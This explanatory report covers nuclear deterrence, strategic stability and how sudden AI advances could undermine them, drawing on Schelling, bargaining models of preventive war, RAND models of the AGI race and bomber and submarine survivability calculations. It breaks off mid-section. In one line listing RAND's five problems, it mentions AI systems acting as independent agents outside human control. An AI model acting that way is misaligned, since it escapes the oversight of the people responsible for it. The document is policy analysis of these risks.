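# Deterrence and Strategic Stability Under Sudden Technological Surprise

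## Deterrence, strategic stability and technological surprise explained

Deterrence means preventing an act by convincing those considering it that it will fail or bring them more harm than benefit. Nuclear-armed states have relied on it since the early Cold War, assuming that no state can destroy a rival's nuclear forces so thoroughly that the rival cannot retaliate. Where that assumption holds, it supports strategic stability, a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to race for new arms in peacetime (arms-race stability). A technological surprise, meaning a new capability that arrives sooner or proves stronger than rivals have prepared for, could upset both deterrence and strategic stability.

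Advanced AI has made the subject more urgent. Some people expect that the first state to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks) will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine and contrasts it with the view that AI will take over much human work without letting any one military prevail over all others. It is still unclear which view is right.

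Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, of the research organisation RAND, expect five national security problems from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The first is a surprise of this sort, which Mitre (2025) called the "wonder weapon" in his US Senate testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. His example is a capability so good at exploiting holes in an enemy's cyber defences that a first cyber strike would leave the victim unable to strike back in kind, though disarming a nuclear power would be a further step. The second problem is a systemic shift in the balance of power, which may favour states that adopt AGI effectively more than the state that invents it. The others are nonexperts who learn to build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act as independent agents outside human control,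 and instability while states and companies race for AGI.

### The power to hurt

A state can deter by denial or by punishment. Denial means hiding, hardening, duplicating or actively protecting a target so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed. Punishment leaves the target exposed and threatens intolerable harm in return. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, points out that the expense of denial comes mostly up front, whereas the difficulty with punishment is making the threat credible. Denial can fail when an attacker has almost nothing to lose by trying, since it may then attack even at very long odds. Nuclear weapons ease the credibility problem with punishment, because leaders take even a small chance of catastrophe seriously.

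Nuclear weapons also changed what punishment can do. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter published in 1966, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that the novelty lay in speed and the order of events, not in the capacity to kill. By August 1945 Japan was defenceless, and the United States could probably have exterminated its population without nuclear weapons, given time and persistence. In earlier great wars, an army usually had to break the opposing army before it could inflict its worst harm on the people behind it. Nuclear weapons let a state do monstrous harm "without first achieving victory", even when it is losing on the battlefield.

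The political scientist James Fearon made this point again in 2025, when he disputed the common suggestion that AGI will matter as much as nuclear weapons did. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 per cent of that of the United States and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny beside any of theirs. Before 1945 such a state would have been close to helpless against a determined major power unless it had a committed ally about as strong as that power. Its nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which is decided by size, strength and skill, and a nuclear crisis to an auction. Each side "bids" by accepting more risk of escalation, and the weaker side may win because it cares more about the outcome.

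If Fearon is right, an enormous lead in wealth or conventional arms would not let a state overrun a nuclear rival. To make that possible, AGI would have to give its owner a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence, and he doubts it could provide either.

### The second strike and the fear of surprise

Schelling's argument holds only if the weapons can survive a surprise attack. If they can't, their efficiency makes them ideal for starting a war. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) compares this to two gunfighters in a Western town. Either can kill the other, but only the slower one dies, so each has a reason to draw first. A nuclear rivalry is steadier when both sides have a second strike, the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing an attack. An arsenal's value therefore depends on how much of it would survive, and 200 bombers that are safe from attack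 may be worth as much as 2,000 with a one-in-ten chance of surviving. The main worry is then counterforce, meaning attack on an opponent's weapons and command systems rather than its cities.

A vulnerable force can lead to a war that nobody wants. Schelling illustrates this with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, and so shoot first in self-defence. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether this reasoning could lead two rational players to disaster.

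His model has few parts. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth *h*, suffering one is worth −*h*, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. With *h* below 1, neither side has a reason of its own to start a war. Now add a known probability *P* that the other side will attack anyway, through irrationality or by mistake. A calculating player still holds back as long as

*P* < 1 − *h*.

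If *h* = 0.5 and each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking without good reason, restraint on both sides is worth 0.64 to each and attacking a restrained opponent is worth 0.4, so both wait. At 80 per cent, the values are 0.04 and 0.1, so both attack at once. Worrying about the other side's worries adds nothing to the danger below the limit, but war is certain above it, so there is no gradual spiral.

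Technology affects the model through *h*. If a new means of finding missiles raises *h* from 0.5 to 0.9 for both sides, the tolerable risk drops from 50 per cent to 10. A 20 per cent risk that both sides previously tolerated is now a reason to attack, though neither side's intentions have changed. For unequal players, Schelling's formula is *P*/(1 − *P*) < (1 − gain)/loss, where the gain is what a side wins by surprising its rival and the loss is what it suffers if the rival surprises it. If only one state acquires the new capability, its own limit falls to about 17 per cent and its rival's to about 36. A 20 per cent risk is then enough to make the state with the new capability attack, and its rival, able to work this out, attacks as well.

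The spiral returns once Schelling drops the assumption of calm players and known risks. Nervous people frighten each other, and warning systems can produce the same effect even among calm ones. These systems can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, and for a given budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A state that feels more exposed will accept weaker evidence of an attack. This makes a mistaken "retaliation" more likely, which gives its rival reason to accept weaker evidence too. Launch on warning, the practice of launching retaliation on sensor evidence before the warheads land, carries this risk most directly. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling therefore calls for forces that need not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory".

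An arms race can be more stable when both sides have large forces, because neither has to panic when it falls a little behind. In Schelling's example, a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an enemy whose missiles each have an even chance of destroying one of the state's. To leave fewer than 100, the attacker must fire just over 200 missiles if the state owns 200, more than 800 if it owns 400, and more than 2,400 if it owns 800. Schelling called the example greatly simplified and did not offer it as a case for arms races. It also assumes that the attacker's accuracy is fixed. If each missile's chance of destroying its target rose to nine in ten, 800 attacking missiles would cut a force of 800 to about 80, fewer than the state needs to deter.

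For this reason, Schelling thought that the US Navy had to keep urgently looking for ways to detect submarines, in case the Soviet Union found one first, but that Americans should hope the problem was insoluble. Soviet leaders who believed their submarines were safe would have less reason to strike early. He also argued that a state may gain by visibly limiting its own ability to attack by surprise, much as a distrustful business partner might buy the other a padlock for their shared vault. *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), a reprint of a 1960 essay, presents arms control as a way of working with an enemy to improve one's own military posture, and so as compatible with national military policy rather than a renunciation of it.

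### Four kinds of surprise

A new weapon (here including a new defence) can undermine the assumption that a state knows which defences its retaliation must overcome. A near-perfect missile shield, for example, would make a rival's missiles useless without destroying them. States respond to such prospects. Fearon thinks worry about American missile defence contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could stop.

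A new way to find or disable existing weapons undermines the assumption that a retaliatory force will survive an attack. The weapons themselves need not change. A submarine, for example, becomes vulnerable once an adversary can detect it. The worst case is a common-cause failure, in which one event or discovery defeats several supposedly independent forces at once. Having submarines, bombers and mobile launchers protects a country if one of them fails separately, but it gives less protection against a discovery that works against a command system they all share.

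If development speeds up, states can no longer assume they will have time to respond. Fearon expects a threatened state to take effective countermeasures, but he grants that their speed depends on politics and organisation. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect countermeasures to come too slowly. Their argument depends on intelligence recursion, which is fully automated AI research in which AI systems build their successors, so that a small lead keeps widening. A fast shift in power also worsens the commitment problem. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, so a declining state may prefer to fight now. That would be a preventive attack, which is aimed at a future shift in power, whereas a preemptive attack is meant to forestall a strike that the attacker thinks is imminent.

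Leaders can falsely believe that any of this has happened even when nothing has been invented. Second-strike deterrence assumes that leaders judge the balance roughly correctly, and the players in Schelling's model act on the values of *h* and *P* they believe to be true. Mueller argues that the real pace of AI matters less for deterrence than what decision-makers believe about it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which the participants who thought AGI would confer a first-mover advantage were the ones who urged a more aggressive response. A state can also trust a disarming capability of its own that would not work. Fearon finds it reassuring that nobody could test such a strike beforehand, but this is only somewhat reassuring, and only if the leader in question understands that an untested system may fail.

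Sarah Kreps thinks the long, ambiguous period before AGI is the riskiest because of the danger of misjudgement, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and states cut corners on safety. Kreps is worried about surprises caused by false beliefs and Brundage about those caused by rapid development, so a faster race meant to reduce the first kind may well make the second worse.

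### What "robust" means

Nobody has reliable odds for any of this. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, how the system works, how probable the outcomes are, or how to value them. For such cases they recommend seeking a robust strategy, one that performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. An optimal strategy is the best one for a single set of expectations and may perform terribly if those expectations are wrong.

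Lempert and his co-authors compare strategies by regret, the gap between how a strategy does in a given future and how the best available strategy would have done there. In an invented example, an all-submarine force scores 100 if submarines stay hard to detect and 10 if a rival learns to track them, while a mixed force scores 85 and 60. The all-submarine force then has regrets of 0 and 50, and the mixed force has regrets of 15 and 0. One can therefore call the mixed force more robust without knowing which future is coming. Lempert and his co-authors add that robust strategies are usually adaptive, combining hedges against bad futures with signposts, which are observations that warn when the plan needs to change.

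The method fits deterrence imperfectly. It depends heavily on which futures count as plausible. Lempert and colleagues would rather include a few impossible futures than miss an important one, but Fearon objects that if one may credit AGI with any power the laws of physics allow, there is no way to protect against the resulting threats and no sensible policy to discuss. Adaptivity can also weaken deterrence, because deterrent threats often depend on rigidity. Lempert and colleagues cite Schelling's game of chicken, in which the driver who cannot swerve wins. And a leader who wants to overturn the existing order may prefer a strategy that brings huge gains in a few futures to a robust one.

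Still, the criterion yields four questions to put to any strategic concept:

1. Does it survive the failure of one assumption?
2. Does it reward striking first?
3. Does it allow time to adapt?
4. Does it depend on observing things that may be hidden?

A concept can do well on one test and badly on another. Launch on warning passes the first in one respect, since retaliation no longer depends on silos surviving a hit. It does badly on the third, because leaders have only minutes to decide, and on the fourth, because everything depends on the sensors. A submarine fleet does much better on the second and third because its owner can wait out an attack and retaliate later, so neither side gains much by hurrying. It has trouble with the fourth because the owner cannot directly see whether a rival has learned to track the boats, and the rival would have every reason to keep that secret.

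## What bargaining models predict when power shifts fast

Schelling's players respond to the balance of forces as it stands. A state may also have to decide what to do when the balance is moving against it, a choice political scientists study with bargaining models. These models start from the puzzle of why states ever fight, since war is destructive and some peaceful division of the disputed prize should leave both sides better off. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gave two main explanations. States may hide the truth about their strength and resolve because bluffing can help them in a negotiation. Or they may have all the information they need and still face the commitment problem, which Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) turned into a general condition for war.

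### When a declining state fights

Two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, indefinitely. Each values a payoff one period away at *d* times the same payoff today, so at *d* = 0.9 the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If they fight, the winner takes the prize for good. The declining state would win with probability *p* today, but only with probability *p* − *D* from the next period on. A war costs the declining state *c*₁ and the rising state *c*₂.

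Fighting today is therefore worth this much to the declining state:

*p*/(1 − *d*) − *c*₁

What can the rising state offer it to hold off? It can give up the whole of today's prize, worth 1. Its promises about later periods have a limit, however. By then it could get (1 − *p* + *D*)/(1 − *d*) − *c*₂ by going to war, and nobody will believe a promise to settle for less. The declining state can count on whatever is left over, so waiting is worth at most:

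1 + *d*[(*p* − *D*)/(1 − *d*) + *c*₂]

It fights if the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to:

*dD*/(1 − *d*) > 1 − *p* + *c*₁ + *d*·*c*₂

The left side is the present value of the bargaining power the declining state is about to lose. The right side is what it gives up by fighting now. It gambles a prize it could have had whole for one period, bears its cost of war, and forgoes the restraint that the rising state's own fear of war would have imposed later. With *d* = 0.9, *p* = 0.5 and both costs at 1, the condition becomes 9*D* > 2.4, so war follows if *D* exceeds about 0.27.

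In this model, war can break out even though both states agree on the odds, understand each other's motives, and want to avoid the costs of fighting. Fearon also points out that the declining state attacks to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it fears being attacked later. Better intelligence and sincere reassurances would not help, since the rising state may be sincere now and still have good reason to demand more later.

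### One jump or several steps

Suppose the declining state's chance of winning drops from 0.5 to 0.2 in a single period. Fighting is worth 4 to it and waiting at most 3.7, so it fights. If the same drop takes three steps of 0.1, working backwards from the last step shows that the best deal the rising state can credibly offer is worth about 4.9, so the states can settle. Even a drop from 0.5 to zero leaves room for a deal if it comes in steps of 0.1, because the best offer is worth about 4.7, still more than the 4 from fighting. Gradual shifts make these deals possible because the rising state has more periods in which it is still weak enough to need peace, and it can make a concession in each.

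"Fast" in this model means fast compared with diplomacy. A period is roughly the time the two sides need to agree on new terms and carry them out. A three-year shift would be gradual for governments that can renegotiate every year, but sudden for governments that need five years to do so.

The example also assumes that the rising state concedes everything it credibly can. Powell chose this assumption because, if even the best credible offer falls short, war follows under any bargaining procedure. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes every offer and keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. With the same numbers, war then follows if *D* exceeds about 0.07, so the three steps of 0.1 no longer prevent it. Gradual change makes a settlement possible, but the rising state must still be willing to concede enough.

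Powell shows that the same mechanism operates when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power, such as Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis or the Golan Heights in 1967. Each concession makes the other side stronger and invites another demand. This need not end in war so long as small concessions cause small shifts in power. The danger arises when one more concession causes a large shift, for example by handing over a mountain pass. If war destroys a fraction *f* of the prize, the probability of winning has to jump by at least *f*/(1 − *f*) to make war certain between patient states. That threshold is 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of the prize, and 100 points if it destroys half, which is larger than any realistic jump.

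A new weapon may also favour whoever strikes first. Powell treats this as another sudden shift in power, because a state that negotiates today gives its rival the chance to strike first tomorrow. If attacking first adds 12.5 points to a state's chance of winning and being attacked subtracts 12.5, patient states have no stable agreement available when war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Fearon doubts that such advantages often start wars on their own. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that July. Fearon thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of workable deals and so make other disputes harder to settle.

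The model also implies some remedies. A rising state may benefit from limiting its new strength, or from transferring some of it to its rival, because this can avert an attack. Fearon sees an example in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let others gain too. Alternatively, if the declining state could commit to fighting later rather than giving in to larger demands, its bargaining power would not fall and it would have no reason to attack now.

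### What a surviving arsenal changes

Nuclear weapons affect the condition through the costs of war. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are both 100, *D* would have to exceed 21, which is impossible because a probability can't fall by more than 1. With the other numbers unchanged, no shift leads to war once each side's costs exceed about 2.1, roughly a fifth of the value of holding the prize forever. Under Fearon's harsher bargaining, the threshold is 4.

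How much the declining state suffers if it attacks today (*c*₁) depends on whether the rising state can retaliate now. How much the rising state would suffer in a later war (*c*₂) depends on whether the declining state's forces survive the new technology. A surprise that threatens the declining state's second strike is therefore destabilizing in two ways, because it raises *D* and lowers *c*₂. If *c*₁ stays at 1 and *c*₂ falls from 1 to zero, the limit on *D* drops from 0.27 to 0.17.

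If *c*₁ is 100, though, the declining state never attacks, even when its own deterrent is about to become worthless, because the whole prize is worth only 10. It would rather be disarmed than start a nuclear war, which is hard to believe of a government that expects to lose everything.

This result no longer holds if the loss is treated as existential. If the prize is worth 100 per period instead of 1, a war cost of 100 is proportionally the same as a cost of 1 was before, and the limit on *D* returns to 0.27, because only the ratio of costs to stakes matters. Much of the disagreement about AI and nuclear stability is about this ratio, because anyone who thinks a rival's superintelligence would mean permanent subjugation sees higher stakes even if the weapons are the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of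 AI on these grounds. They think it is particularly plausible if a state will not or cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others.

Existential stakes don't make war rational by themselves. If leaders expect a nuclear exchange to destroy their country as surely as defeat would, *c*₁ is existential too and attacking gains them nothing. Much also depends on *c*₂. Suppose the declining state values the prize at 100 per period, while the rising state values it at 1 and would still suffer 100 in a war. The rising state would rather give up the entire prize than fight for it, so its rival can safely wait. If there were no retaliation, so that *c*₂ was zero, the declining state would attack if *D* exceeded 0.17, although it would now suffer 100 in a war. Preserving the ability to retaliate therefore matters most when leaders are most afraid of losing.

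Powell describes a separate route to war, in which a state could deter its rival indefinitely but considers the permanent expense worse than the expected losses from removing the threat by force. Force would rarely look attractive against a nuclear rival, because those losses would be so great. Still, the expense of deterrence is a reason to prefer defences that are cheap to maintain.

### Weapons built in secret

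So far, the shift in power has been one that neither state chose, as when one economy grows faster than another. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large and rapid shifts come from a decision to invest in arms. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it and there is no war. In the worked example, a state choosing openly how far to arm would stop short of 0.27, because arming further would provoke an attack before it had the weapons. The threat of preventive war can then most credibly deter the same large shifts that cause war in Powell's model.

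A state that expects to escape detection may be tempted to arm in secret and present its rivals with a fait accompli. Because the rivals know this, they may strike without conclusive evidence that the state is arming. In their formal appendix, Debs and Monteiro compare the cost of arming with the discounted gain in what the state could expect from a war. If the gain is smaller than the cost, the state has little reason to arm.

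A hypothetical example shows how an innocent state can become a target. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival is secretly building a decisive weapon. Intelligence services detect four in five real programmes and raise a false alarm about one innocent state in ten. After an alarm, the chance that the programme exists is two in three, so a state that attacks on every alarm will be wrong a third of the time. Without an alarm, the chance is still just over 5 per cent. If falling victim to the weapon would be twenty times as bad as fighting a preventive war, as it easily could be when a state's survival is at stake, the state does better to attack even when its intelligence services have found nothing.

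In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) model a state that invests in a nuclear programme over time while an observer state imperfectly monitors its efforts and progress. Without a nonproliferation deal, the observer holds off attacking until the bomb seems imminent. Chance determines when the programme advances and when the observer finds out. Depending on the timing, the investing state may get the bomb by surprise, the two states may have a crisis over suspected progress, or the observer may start a preventive war because it wrongly believes the bomb is imminent.

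Waiting makes sense here partly because the observer can survive acting too late. Bas and Coe prove in their appendix that once the rival has nuclear weapons, the observer makes an offer the rival will accept, and there is no war. An observer that misjudges the timing gets a worse bargain but keeps its own forces. If the new capability might disarm the observer, it could not count on keeping them, so it would have reason to attack earlier and on weaker evidence.

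Speed has a similar effect. If a programme in its final stage has a 10 per cent chance of success each month, and the observer learns of that stage three months after it begins, the weapon will already exist in 27 per cent of cases. At 50 per cent per month, it will exist in almost 88 per cent. A policy of watching and waiting that works tolerably against a slow programme is close to useless against a fast one, even with equally good intelligence.

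### Is ambiguity or speed the greater danger?

In their chapters of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about which of these problems is worse. Kreps builds on the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which states that cannot tell a rival's defensive measures from offensive ones assume the worst and respond in kind. She argues that AI makes the two harder to tell apart because progress is hidden in datasets, private code and computing clusters, and there are no missiles to count. Her historical example is 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises. Nuclear weapons were also changing very fast in those years, so it is hard to separate the effects of ambiguity from those of speed in this example.

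The case for a faster race rests on three assumptions. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long period of ambiguity that a faster race could shorten. She assumes enough transparency for governments to follow a rival's progress through published evaluations and the scale of its computing. She also hopes that AGI will calm crises by helping leaders forecast how a rival will interpret their moves. She concedes that transparency creates its own prisoner's dilemma, because a state that opens up while its rival hides may end up worse off.

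In 2025, Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. On that timetable, there would hardly be a long ambiguous period to cut short. To support his warning about corner-cutting, he points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each say in their safety policies that they may relax safeguards if others do. Companies had sometimes held models back for many months before release, but two years later they were giving outside testers a few days or weeks. Brundage grants that better testing procedures explain some of this change.

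The bargaining models support part of each argument. In Debs and Monteiro, transparency keeps the peace, which favours Kreps. A longer wait also gives mistakes more time to happen. If the risk of a mistaken war is 2 per cent a year, the total risk is about 33 per cent over twenty years but only 6 per cent over three. But the three-year race is safer only if haste does not push the yearly risk above about 13 per cent, and in the commitment model haste turns a shift that states could settle into one they fight over. Kreps's proposal combines speed with openness, but nothing guarantees that a fast race will be open. A fast and secret race would be the worst case on either account, and competing companies and states are likely to produce one if nobody makes them disclose anything.

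### RAND's models of the AGI race

In these models, states bargain over the consequences of a shift in power. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), by researchers at RAND, models the earlier decision of whether to race for the technology that would cause the shift. Two identical countries each choose, once and simultaneously, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. The winner gets *A* and the other gets *B*, both positive. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse or war.

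Everything then depends on whether

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If so, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. If *c* is larger, the countries face a coordination game, in which restraint is the best reply to restraint and acceleration is still the best reply to acceleration. Take *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, which puts the dividing line at *c* = 2:

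| Shared cost | Neither accelerates | One accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 1 (prisoner's dilemma) | 6 each | 7 for the racer, 3 for the other | 5 each |
| *c* = 3 (coordination game) | 6 each | 5 for the racer, 1 for the other | 3 each |

Mutual acceleration is stable in both rows, and would remain so however high *c* went, because the model assumes that one reckless country is enough to incur the whole of *c*, even if the careful country gets to AGI first. A country therefore can't reduce the cost by holding back if its rival races. If a second racer added another 3 to the cost in the lower row, mutual acceleration would be worth 0 and holding back would be worth 1, so restraint would be the best choice whatever the rival did. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that letting the risk grow with the number of racers would change the game.

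The model also assumes that *B* is positive, meaning that the loser of the race still benefits from AGI as it spreads. Anyone who thinks the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage should make *B* very negative. At *B* = −100, the dividing line in the example rises from 2 to 27.5, so a belief in total victory is almost enough to guarantee a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute this case for racing, arguing that AGI may not deliver complete domination and that racing makes catastrophe much more likely than its supporters admit. They add that racing makes sense if the opponent is certain to race, but that a country's own choices affect whether its opponent does.

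Abraham and colleagues also model a repeated game in which each round carries some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. Until then, both countries collect smaller returns from ordinary AI progress. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, restraint can be stable in a prisoner's dilemma only if the careful pace yields higher returns before AGI arrives than racing alone would. With *c* = 1 in the example, the difference must exceed 0.11 per round if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is 10 per cent, and 1 per round if it is 50 per cent, so cooperation gets harder as AGI gets closer.

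Threats of retaliation make restraint easier. Suppose both countries promise to stay at the baseline pace but to accelerate permanently if either cheats. Let a round without AGI be worth 1 to each country under mutual restraint, 0.5 to each when both race, and 1.5 to a country that races alone. Restraint holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below one half, even though cheating is worth more at first. The threat works only if each country can detect cheating, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so heavily. In their model, the countries cannot attack each other.

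Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models competition between the United States and China as a sequence of games. In the first, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation would produce the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, each of which makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable.

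Repetition helps in one RAND model and hurts in the other. Fearon gave a likely reason in 1995, using the same gunfighters as Schelling. Repeated play supports cooperation only if a player who has been cheated survives to punish the cheat. When losing one round can mean permanent elimination, no amount of future interaction makes trust safe. The hopeful result in Abraham and colleagues therefore depends on the loser keeping enough power to retaliate, much as peace in the commitment model depends on *c*₂.

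Cooperation becomes possible again when Root adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate, such as misuse, loss of control or the spread of dangerous capabilities. These could give both countries a reason to support nonproliferation. The other RAND model gives a similar result when *c* rises above the dividing line, and both results depend on what each country believes about the risks. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and judge the risks alike. If Washington instead thinks *c* is 3 while Beijing thinks it is 1, Beijing will accelerate no matter what Washington does, and Washington's best reply is to accelerate too.

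## Calculating whether a retaliatory force survives

Peace in the bargaining models depends heavily on whether a state could still retaliate after a first strike. RAND began to calculate this in 1951, when the US Air Force asked how it should base its bombers overseas. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician, realized that the answer depended on how many bombers would survive a Soviet attack as well as on logistics.

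### Bombers on the ground

In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) judged bases by their distances to the targets, to the best points for entering Soviet defences, to supplies in the United States, and to the bases from which Soviet bombers could attack. A base close to the Soviet Union shortens the trip for both American and Soviet bombers. The team then estimated the cost of destroying the same set of Soviet industrial targets under each basing system, including the cost of aircraft lost on the ground.

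Under the Air Force's original plan, most of its roughly 1,600 B-47 medium bombers and reconnaissance aircraft would wait on some 30 American bases and move to about 70 bases overseas once war began. Wohlstetter's team calculated that a single mass Soviet strike with 120 bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers before they left home. With enough warning for crews to fly the aircraft away, losses would be under 20 per cent. Bombers already overseas would be worse off, because they would rarely get enough warning to leave.

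The team preferred to keep the bombers in the United States and land them abroad only to refuel, so that each would spend just two or three hours on a base near enemy territory. Refuelling in the air would have avoided foreign bases altogether, but the tankers would have made the campaign 3.2 times as expensive.

Wohlstetter and colleagues also checked what would happen if they had underestimated the Soviet Union. Extra operating bases offered little safety, since the Soviets could build more bombs. Evacuation and short, irregular stops remained much more effective, because larger bombs were no better than small ones against aircraft that had already left. In one comparison, better defences for overseas bases raised the cost of each bomber bought by 30 per cent but cut the cost of each bomber that survived to fight by 35 per cent.

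RAND's follow-up study, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), was bleaker. In one simulated attack, 148 Soviet bombers, about a fifth of the estimated force, avoided most of the radar and destroyed 95 per cent of the American aircraft. Official war games had given more reassuring results, but their designers had assumed that warning would arrive. RAND's analysts concluded that matching the Soviet Union plane for plane was irrelevant to deterrence. They recommended spending about 5 per cent of the budget for the bombers and their defence on ensuring that a significant part of the force, whatever its size, would survive an attack.

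The Air Force took only part of this advice. RAND's own history of its air-base research, published in 2021, credits the 1954 study with convincing Air Force leaders that the problem was urgent. They brought the bombers home but chose to refuel them in the air, partly because Soviet hydrogen bombs had made the forward refuelling bases more vulnerable. They also spread the bombers over more bases, improved early warning and kept part of the force on alert.

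Submarines offered another way to avoid being an easy target. The Navy developed Polaris, a missile that a submerged submarine could fire, and the first submarine to carry it went on patrol in 1960. Polaris did not come from RAND's basing studies, but RAND's 1959 memorandum *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* lists extensions of the Polaris concept alongside barges and mobile land-based missiles. A secret Pentagon study later in the 1960s influenced the fleet more directly. *STRAT-X* (Grier, 2010) describes it as an inspiration for the Trident submarine missiles.

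These calculations showed what a well-planned attack could do, not that one was likely, a distinction the 1956 team made itself. The physicist Patrick Blackett nevertheless complained in 1962 that Wohlstetter had not thought deeply enough about what a nuclear war would mean for a government that started one. The forecasts of Soviet forces were also less reliable than the arithmetic. One attack that RAND studied for 1961 used 250 Soviet intercontinental missiles, but American intelligence estimated in September of that year that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers.

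### Ten submarines and a shared weakness

Suppose a state has ten submarines, and an attacker would find and destroy each one with probability 0.9. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of losing all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. The chance that at least one survives is therefore about 0.65, and one submarine may be enough to destroy many cities.

| Force | Chance that nothing survives |
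|---|---|
| Ten submarines, each lost with probability 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Ten submarines, each lost with probability 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Twenty submarines, each lost with probability 0.9 | 0.12 |
| Ten submarines at 0.9 plus a second, independent and equally hard force | 0.12 |
| The same two forces, with a 0.2 chance of a common-cause failure | 0.30 |

The small step from 0.9 to 0.99 turns a bad gamble for the attacker into a good one. The last row is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.12, where 0.2 is the chance that one discovery defeats both forces and 0.12 is the chance that both fail separately if it does not. A third or fourth force would not help much, because the total cannot fall below 0.2 while all the forces share the weakness.

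In the table, doubling the fleet works exactly as well as adding a second kind of force, but only because the model treats each submarine's fate as independent of the others. That is implausible for ten boats built to the same design. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival has secretly learned to track submarines, and that each boat is lost with probability 0.99 if it has and 0.1 if it hasn't. The average risk per boat is then about 0.28. Raising that average to the tenth power gives a chance of about three in a million of losing the whole fleet, when the correct figure is 18 per cent.

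Adding ten more submarines would reduce the risk of failure only to 16 per cent. Adding ten land-based launchers instead, with the same odds but a weakness unrelated to submarine tracking, would reduce it to about 3 per cent. If both forces depend on one command system that has a 5 per cent chance of failing in an attack, the risk rises to 8 per cent. Extra copies of one force do very little against a weakness they all share, so variety is worth paying for to the extent that the forces fail for different reasons.

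The 18 per cent average is only the defender's estimate. The attacker knows whether it can track the submarines, and if it can, it sees a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all. The defender's belief that the risk is modest does not deter such an attacker.

The American forces that RAND examined in 1956 were varied but not very independent. The United States had bombers at home, bombers and tactical aircraft on foreign bases, and aircraft on carriers at sea, but all of them were concentrated at a few exposed points and were likely to get too little warning. In RAND's simulation, strikes on the overseas bases and carriers, timed to coincide with the attack on the United States, left only 5 to 10 per cent of the overseas bombers surviving.

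Nobody can measure the chance of a common-cause failure the way they might measure an engine's reliability, because the discovery that would cause it may not have happened yet. The 0.2 and the 5 per cent are invented. Analysts can still use the model to identify which investments would help even if the chance were high, which also matters when choosing a posture under uncertainty.

### How accuracy and sensing change the odds

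For a fixed target, the chance of destruction depends mainly on two distances. One is the lethal radius *R*, within which the explosion destroys the target. The other is the circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of the circle in which half of the missiles land. A standard approximation for a missile that works properly is:

chance of destruction = 1 − 0.5^((*R*/CEP)²)

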